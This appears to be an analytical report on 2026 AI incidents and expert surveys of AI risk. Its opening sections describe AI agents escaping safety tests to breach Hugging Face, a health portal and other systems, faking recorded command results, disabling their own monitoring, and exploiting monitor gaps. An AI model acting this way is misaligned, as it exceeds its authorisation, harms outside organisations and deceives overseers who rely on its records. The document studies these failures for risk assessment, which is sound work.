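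The agents obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

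This account of the harm comes from the two companies, because METR didn't investigate the extent of the security damage. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too many transcripts to read themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The attack probably meets the conduct part of California's definition of catastrophic risk, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and the damage the companies describe is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. On the scale Stix and colleagues use for loss of control, the attack was a deviation, the mildest degree.

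The attack did much more damage to assumptions that institutions relied on. AI companies study dangerous abilities in isolated environments because they expect the danger to stay inside, but this attack came from a safety test. The records of such tests also became less trustworthy. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that in at least 96 of them, an agent had faked the recorded result of a command. All the fakes METR found were obvious small experiments, but investigators depend on these records when something goes wrong.

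### Australia's health portal and other breaches

Organisations other than Hugging Face were also affected. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had accessed a national health data portal, part of the Medicare system, without authorisation in June, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. The public learned of it only in September. OpenAI also confirmed that agents had accessed the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Commerce without permission. In another case, agents took 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT and put them on outside hosting sites. OpenAI couldn't warn those people because it had removed the information linking the images to their accounts.

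By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies, about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. For some, the activity was little more than a nuisance, such as agents using public wiki pages as message boards. OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to find out how far the activity went (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*, 2026).

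Anthropic, Meta and Google reported smaller breaches. In each case, somebody had misconfigured a security test and left it connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. A Meta model changed another company's internal systems. Google's Gemini guessed credentials and got into three companies, and Anthropic's Claude models reached the working systems of three more, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI fuori controllo, cosa sapere prima di usarli*. In one of the Anthropic cases, testers had told the model to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address.

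None of these breaches came near a threshold, but they showed that telling a model it is in a simulation doesn't protect anyone if the simulation is connected to the real world. The Australian case also showed that a government can go months without knowing, or without telling the public, that an AI agent has been in its systems.

### Incidents since October

The most telling of the later cases didn't involve a large AI company. On 25 October an AI hacking tool called ARTEX got into WorkOS, an American technology company, and downloaded customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and parts of their conversations with sales and support staff. The download had finished by the time a WorkOS employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October. A security researcher came forward and said that his tool had accidentally escaped from a test and that he had deleted the data. WorkOS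 and an outside firm confirmed that the tool was his, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). Nobody has publicly explained how it escaped.

The harm was again far below any threshold. But the controls OpenAI and its rivals have added to their own laboratories would not necessarily stop one person with a capable tool, and there are many more such people than large AI companies.

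OpenAI's agents also weakened their own monitoring in two incidents in early October while doing routine work, and the company said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)).

In November, computer failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, fuelled rumours by saying on television that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, although he was 98% certain the failures weren't cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The outages are slight evidence that the world has become weirder, because a cabinet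 secretary could treat rogue AI as a possible cause of a routine failure, but they aren't evidence of harm from AI.

### Pauses, a shelved release and a lawsuit

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. It first paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic said in an August post that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

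OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Shelving it probably cost OpenAI more than either pause, because it delayed a product that customers would have paid for.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach.

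On 16 November California sued OpenAI, accusing it of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

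California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

### How much cybercrime comes from AI

The incidents so far were mostly accidents during tests. Criminals cause far greater losses. The total losses Americans reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to nearly $21 billion.

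We can confidently attribute only a small part of that rise to AI. The FBI's report for 2025 put losses in complaints that mentioned AI at about $893 million. Even if AI caused all of those losses and caused no losses in 2022, they would account for about 8% of the increase. Inflation accounts for slightly more, roughly $1 billion.

The $893 million figure could be too low, because victims often can't tell that a voice or message was generated by AI. It could also be too high, because some of those crimes would have happened without AI, and a fraudster can sell shares in a fake AI company without using AI.

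The timing doesn't point to AI as the main cause either. Reported losses nearly tripled between 2019 and 2022, from $3.5 billion to $10.3 billion, before ChatGPT was widely available. They only doubled over the next three years. Criminals may now rely on AI to keep losses growing, but the totals can't show whether they do.

The losses exceed California's $1 billion threshold many times over, but they don't qualify as a single incident because they are spread across about a million separate complaints a year. Their effect on trust is clearer. Cheap software can now copy a familiar voice, so a bank can no longer safely accept one over the phone as proof of identity.

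### Ordinary faults or early signs of a harder problem

On the optimistic reading, the agents' attacks resulted from engineering and oversight faults, which companies know how to fix. A threat-hunting manager at the security firm Forescout makes this case in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. He argues that instructions to a model can't make up for weak infrastructure, and that security teams have faced the same problem with human users for decades. His firm sells security products and so benefits from this conclusion, but a lot of evidence supports it.

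OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff must now pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

The test was also badly suited to its purpose. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, should prevent much of this behaviour.

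On a pessimistic reading, these faults explain how the agents got out but not why they kept going. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and OpenAI says the training reinforced some of the cheating. Companies can remove impossible tasks from a test, but customers will always give agents some impossible tasks.

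Fixes may also fail to keep up as companies run more agents. OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. Suppose it had launched 20,000 agents, making the 700 attackers 3.5% of the total. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven attackers, but a company running a million agents on similar tasks would still have about 350. The true number should be lower because most work is less likely than a hacking test to prompt such attacks, but a single agent that finds a way out can tell the others how to do it.

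The September escape came after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to California's complaint, the company detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws and said it had found no easy way to escape that would also have evaded its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found a weakness that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this.

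Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more pessimistic. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a catastrophe by nearly every financial threshold. His forecast window runs from March to September 2027, so people will soon be able to check whether agents are close to that capable.

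The two readings are compatible. Poor engineering allowed the July attack, and better engineering would probably have prevented it. The disagreement is about whether the same kind of engineering will still work when agents are better at finding flaws and hiding what they do, and nobody has shown that it will work for the next generation of models.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

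The number of reported incidents won't settle the matter, because it depends on how hard companies look. It also needs to be compared with how much agents are used. If incidents doubled from 80 to 160 while agents did ten times as much work, the rate would have fallen by 80%. Other evidence would be more useful:

| Evidence | If the faults are fixable | If the problem is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents per million agent runs | Fall and stay low as models improve | Rise again with each more capable model |
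| Impossible tasks, with the usual safeguards off | Agents stop and report the problem | Agents look for ways round their limits |
| Causes of new incidents | Mostly known mistakes, such as a test left online | Mostly routes that experienced engineers had missed |
| Independent searches of agents' records | Find little that the monitors missed | Find activity that agents had hidden |
| Changes to training | Remove the behaviour in unfamiliar situations too | Remove it only in the situations that developers trained for |

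A drop in detected misbehaviour could mean either that agents have become better behaved or that they have become harder to catch. Independent searches are the best way to tell the difference. METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, whether the planned remedies would address that cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances (The Decoder). Its own inquiry in July and August did not cover these questions, and it expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

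## How likely do experts think such outcomes are?

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thinks a major harm event is more likely than not by 2050. None of the AI incidents of 2026 would meet the survey's definition of one. The same experts consider a global catastrophe far less likely. Researchers have asked much less about the outcomes in between, so most estimates of those come from comparing answers to different questions.

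### A major harm event by 2050

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and people who work on AI policy. The ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risks. Respondents gave numerical forecasts and explained their reasoning in writing.

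The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035, which is a fairly steady risk of about 4% a year. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, but they suggest that the experts as a group don't expect one especially dangerous period.

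Forecasters most often named infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as the likely cause, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Most of these are familiar kinds of disaster, so the forecasts point more towards an unstable world than a weird one.

Forecasts depend heavily on how much harm an event must cause to count. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In January 2025, the median forecast among 135 forecasters on the site was 75%. That is almost five times the rough LEAP figure for 2031, even though the Metaculus question covers only malfunctions and requires twice as many deaths. The most likely explanation is that its financial threshold is a hundred times lower.

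### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP also asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

| By the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

By the experts' estimates, rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because faster progress gives governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever get this large. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

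The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute calculated what share of each expert's estimate came from AI. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

Those shares partly depend on what people count as an AI catastrophe. Some respondents thought AI would become so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the non-AI causes as large, separate risks. If two countries fought a nuclear war after AI had helped both choose targets, the first group might count it as an AI catastrophe and the second might not.

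### Why the medians can't be subtracted

Any AI catastrophe on this scale would also be a major harm event, since it would kill far more than 50 people. If one forecaster gave both probabilities under the same assumptions, the difference between them would be the chance of major harm without a global catastrophe. The gap between 62% and 5% therefore suggests that experts see a substantial chance of such an outcome, though not necessarily 57%.

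One problem is that the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three experts gave these forecasts:

| | Major harm event | Global catastrophe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 70% | 5% | 65 points |
| Expert B | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Expert C | 40% | 1% | 39 points |
| Median | 62% | 5% | 39 points |

The medians match the survey's. Subtracting one from the other gives 57 points, but the median of the experts' individual differences is 39. Subtracting the medians completely hides Expert B's view that nearly any major harm from AI would turn into a catastrophe.

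The forecasts also rest on different assumptions, because the 62% covers every speed of progress and the 5% applies only if progress is rapid. Experts would probably have given a higher chance of major harm too if they had assumed rapid progress.

Weighting the catastrophe forecasts by how likely each scenario is makes the two roughly comparable. In LEAP's first report, experts on average gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk of catastrophe by 2050 in the moderate scenario is between 1% and 5%, the weighted average is about 2% to 4%. Those weights have problems, described below, but no plausible set would bring the chance of catastrophe anywhere near 62%. The middle range is wide, though nobody can calculate its exact size from these answers.

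### Democracy, cybercrime and restrictions on AI

LEAP's questions on democracy and crime relate more closely to the slower kinds of instability. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada) will have become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

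The chance that at least one does so must be higher than the 25% chance that two or more do. If all eight had the same independent risk, that 25% would imply a risk of about 12% for each country and a 64% chance for at least one. The true figure should be lower, because democracies influence one another and tend to get into trouble at the same time. Even so, it is much higher than the probability experts give to a global catastrophe, and the outcome could last for decades.

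The cybercrime forecasts are less dramatic than they look. These are the median expert's predictions for the losses Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025:

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid scenario, experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031. Many expected AI to make fraud more convincing through deepfakes and personalised messages. But the median forecasts imply that reported cybercrime losses will grow by 14% a year from 2025 to 2031 with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress, both below the growth of about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The FBI's figures for 2026 will provide an early test of these forecasts.

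Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

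Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought that Anthropic's decision to hold back its earlier Mythos model showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others argued that companies' voluntary restraint would substitute for government action. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for the second view.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. One of its questions comes closer than most to covering the whole range of futures. It asks people to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity:

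- extremely good, for instance because people's lives improve rapidly;
- good overall;
- roughly neutral;
- bad overall;
- extremely bad, for instance because humanity dies out.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The median probability was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. These low figures suggest that many researchers put most of their probability on the three outcomes in the middle, though 64% gave at least some chance to both extremes.

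Grace and colleagues also quote the medians for all five outcomes from a separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers. These were 20% for extremely good, 27% for good overall, 16% for neutral, 10% for bad overall and 2% for extremely bad. The middle three add up to 53%, but adding medians is unreliable. All five add up to only 75%, although they are supposed to cover every possibility.

Of the five options, the one that is bad overall comes closest to an intermediate outcome, but it is a poor match because the question is about the long run. Someone who expected twenty years of unemployment and unrest followed by great prosperity could reasonably choose "extremely good".

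In a different question, respondents rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. In 2023, 86% thought AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening inequality. People might worry about something because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so these answers aren't forecasts.

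AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers were still more worried about false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

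The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. Across three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave a chance of at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Because people tend to pick round numbers like 5% and 10%, this small rise past half was enough to double the median. The mean answer to the most general version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

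A poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026 is a more recent but much weaker source. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that about 19% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be somewhat negative, 10% expected it to be extremely negative, and 49% expected it to be good. These are shares of people, not probabilities, but about twice as many researchers expected a somewhat negative effect as an extremely negative one.

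### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The most detailed study of particular harms is by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, who questioned 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. This study had three rounds. The experts divided their probability among five levels of severity for each of 24 risks over the next five years. The top three levels were:

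| Level | Deaths or casualties | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

Intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy, could also count as catastrophic. The published levels leave unclear how to classify a loss of $50 billion.

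If organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The estimate for competition between developers or states was 16.6%.

These figures are less alarming than the word "catastrophic" suggests. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic in this study, but only as a major harm event in LEAP. Many of the outcomes Saeri and colleagues call catastrophic would be intermediate outcomes. The experts also gave substantial probability to the levels just below catastrophic, which suggests they were more certain about whether harm would occur than about how large it would be.

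Even allowing for this, the Delphi panel looks more pessimistic than LEAP's. Its 21.5% estimate for a single risk is higher than LEAP's estimate of roughly 16% for any major harm event by 2031, even though LEAP counts events with as few as 50 deaths. The Delphi study also counts intangible harm, which may explain some of the difference.

It is tempting to combine the 24 figures into one overall risk, but the study doesn't support this. Adding up 18 risks of 10% gives 180%, which is impossible. If the 18 were independent, the chance that at least one happened would be

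1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If all the risks were different descriptions of the same few disasters, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%. The researchers also describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and say small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below 10%.

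The experts then assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. This cut the number of risks above 10% from 18 to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%. Two of the five were dangerous capabilities and weapons or cyberattacks. The others were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Those three could build up gradually without any single disaster, which makes them harder to stop with a safety test or a ban on a particular model.

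### Who agrees to answer

Most people who receive these surveys don't answer them. AI Impacts sent its latest one to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) offered 8,000 researchers $50 for ten minutes' work, and only 120 took part.

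A low response rate doesn't always bias the result. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates. But they could only compare known characteristics, and people who worry about AI might be more willing to answer than colleagues with the same job and seniority. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. AI Impacts probably also reaches too few people at the leading companies, because they now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

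Self-selection can greatly affect these estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a question about the likelihood of extinction or severe disempowerment, adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who go to such an event are clearly not typical, though slightly different wording and the two years between the surveys may also explain part of the gap.

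Experts' professions seem to affect their forecasts less than people often assume. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between groups of experts and found significant differences in only 32, about 8%, where chance alone would produce about 5%. There was no consistent tendency for economists to be more sceptical or company employees more excited.

It is less clear whether the public is more worried than experts. LEAP's public respondents gave a major harm event a much lower probability than experts did, but the American voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated AI's risks as both more likely and more damaging than experts did. One possible explanation is that the public expects less progress than experts do, as it did on 71% of forecasts in LEAP's early waves. People could think that AI won't become very capable and still expect it to do them more harm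 than good.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts has tested how wording affects forecasts by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked about *tasks* predicted a 50% chance that machines could do every one better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For those asked about *occupations*, the date was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Another pair of questions differed only in whether people gave a date for a set probability or a probability for a set date. The expected wait was 17 years with one version and 34 with the other.

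The answers about extinction were more consistent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. However, people who answered about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI gave slightly higher probabilities than people who answered about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

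AI researchers seem much less worried about existential risk when they are asked open questions. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named it as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can believe there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about problems that affect their work now.

LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), originally presented 23% as the average expert's probability that AI progress would be rapid by 2030. In November 2025, readers objected to this wording on two grounds. One was that the survey had asked which scenario would match reality *best*, so "rapid" could be the best match even if AI fell short of parts of its description.

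The other, more serious objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't the same as a probability. The question asked what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. An expert who was sure the panel would be split, with 23% choosing "rapid", could answer 23%. So could an expert who thought there was a 23% chance that AI would advance so far that everybody chose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody would. Only the second expert would be giving the probability of a clearly rapid world.

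The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't affect the Wave 9 forecasts for each scenario, because each is conditional on that scenario happening. It does affect any overall risk calculated by averaging them, including the rough 2% to 4% above.

Better wording would still leave a lot of uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer. On whether AI would help solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, a quarter of experts gave a chance of at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. There may be similar disagreement behind the median of 62% for major harm. Superforecasters' poor record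 on the speed of AI progress is a reason not to treat their 70% as a correction to that figure.

### What the surveys don't ask

None of these surveys asked directly how likely AI is to cause years of upheaval from which societies then recover. Each has a question that covers part of this:

| Survey | Closest question | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Will an AI-driven event kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage? | Upheaval without a single large event |
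| Grace and colleagues | How good or bad will AI be in the long run? | Bad periods that end |
| Saeri and colleagues | How severe will each of 24 harms be within five years? | Several harms at once, and recovery |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | How likely and how damaging are 18 risks? | Numerical probabilities |

LEAP's 62% is an imperfect measure of instability, because a single plane crash could count without making the world unstable, and a decade of high unemployment and political violence might not count if no single event was large enough.

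A better survey would ask each person to divide 100% probability among a few futures that can't overlap, such as little disruption, upheaval followed by recovery within ten years, lasting decline without mass death, and the death of more than 10% of humanity. It would repeat the question for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Researchers could then average the answers for each future, avoiding the problems with medians.

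Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts and voters about economic, political and existential risks together. Both groups rated civilisational collapse as much less likely than economic instability or loss of privacy, but more damaging. Voters who thought a financial meltdown was likely also tended to think a catastrophe was likely, while experts mostly treated such risks as independent. If the voters are right that these risks are connected, a long unstable period would be dangerous even if no single crisis in it was.

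## Would an unstable period settle down or lead to catastrophe?

Crises are more dangerous if each one makes the next more likely or harder to survive. An unstable period could then end in catastrophe because too many dangers arrive at once, or because smaller harms weaken society until it can't withstand a shock. People could also lose the power to put things right, even if daily life stayed calm.

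Researchers have developed each of these ideas into an argument with several steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. For example, proof that AI could black out a continent wouldn't show that the continent could never recover.

### Too many dangers at once

Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos*, from early 2025, is his typical story of how AI could go wrong, not his forecast of what will happen. Like Barak's "hot mess", it has no single cause. The argument goes like this:

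1. Developers make AI reliable enough to give companies and armies a large advantage, but they don't know how to make superintelligence safe.
2. The step from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. People still have a lot of influence during that time, but they are under great pressure.
3. At least three companies are within six months of one another, so each expects to lose its place if it slows down. Governments want the same advantage.
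4. Nobody has a detailed plan, and it is unclear whether companies or the military are in charge.
5. Misuse, rogue AI, seizures of power and conflict between the United States and China all become serious possibilities at about the same time.

Hobbhahn concludes that hasty decisions and bad luck could together cause a catastrophe, and that nobody can predict which danger would set it off. He doesn't say how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but he allows that one might leave no survivors.

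The step from serious danger to disaster is the weakest in the argument. Hobbhahn compares the period to the Cold War combined with the confusion that started the First World War. The tensions of 1914 led to a world war, but the Cold War lasted more than forty years without a nuclear one. If the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year, it added up to about 36% over 44 years. A three-year transition would need a risk of about 14% a year to be equally dangerous. The argument therefore depends on the period being far more dangerous than that, which tension alone doesn't guarantee.

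Recent events also cast some doubt on the third premise. Hobbhahn thought it extremely unlikely that any company in this position would pause voluntarily, but OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. However, those pauses lasted only weeks, and he was describing a later stage, when companies would have more to gain.

### Weakened systems, then a trigger

Most writing about existential catastrophe from AI imagines one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an alternative called accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a shock it once would have survived brings it down. Her argument has four premises:

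1. AI causes many harms that a society could survive individually, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses.
2. These harms reinforce one another and damage the things a society needs to recover, including trust, working markets and a government that can act.
3. Once these are weak enough, a fairly small shock can spread from one system to the next.
4. Countries depend on one another so much that the failure spreads around the world.

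The conclusion is that the world could collapse and never recover, without any superintelligence.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the global economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder for people to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

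This example doesn't illustrate the third premise very well, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents aren't a small trigger. They would be a disaster for a healthy society too.

The claim that the world would never recover is even more doubtful. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide within weeks, but the same connections helped companies develop and distribute vaccines, so it is poor evidence that the world can't recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an analysis that found permanent collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

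The second premise is stronger, and it matters for lesser disasters too. Suppose a disaster happens only if four safeguards all fail, and each has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if the first failure strains the other three so much that each then has a 70% chance of failing, the chance of disaster rises to 0.3 × 0.7³, or about 10%. Someone who studied each safeguard separately would greatly underestimate the danger.

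### How often shocks would overlap

A rough calculation shows how quickly a society could run out of time to recover. If shocks arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each takes *T* years to recover from, the chance that another arrives before recovery is

1 − e^(−λ*T*)

The table uses a recovery time of three months, so *T* is 0.25. The last column gives the average length of a stretch in which there is always at least one shock to recover from.

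| Shocks per year | Chance that another arrives before recovery | Average stretch of disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 3.4 months |
| 4 | 63% | 5.2 months |
| 12 | 95% | 19 months |

The percentages are also the share of time that the society spends recovering from a shock. Life is normal more than three-quarters of the time with one shock a year, but only about 5% of the time with 12 a year, even though the individual shocks are no worse.

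The model leaves out several things that could make matters worse. For example, it assumes that recovery from a shock always takes three months, no matter how many other shocks people are still recovering from. But the same engineers, officials and insurers might have to deal with all of them. If they could handle only one shock at a time, then with one shock a year, the average delay before they started on each would be about two weeks. With three a year, it would be four and a half months. With four or more, the backlog would keep growing.

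Shocks can also cause other shocks, as when a cyberattack leads to a bank run. If each shock causes an average of *n* others, and *n* is below 1, one shock leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *n*) shocks, including itself. The total is 2 if *n* is 0.5 and 10 if *n* is 0.9. If *n* is above 1, the chain can grow until something outside it changes.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Two shocks on opposite sides of the world may not interfere with each other, and people may learn to prevent or repair the next one. The model also does not include catastrophe. An overlap could mean two tiring months for a hospital's IT staff, so the 63% is not a probability of collapse.

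### Institutions that stop needing people

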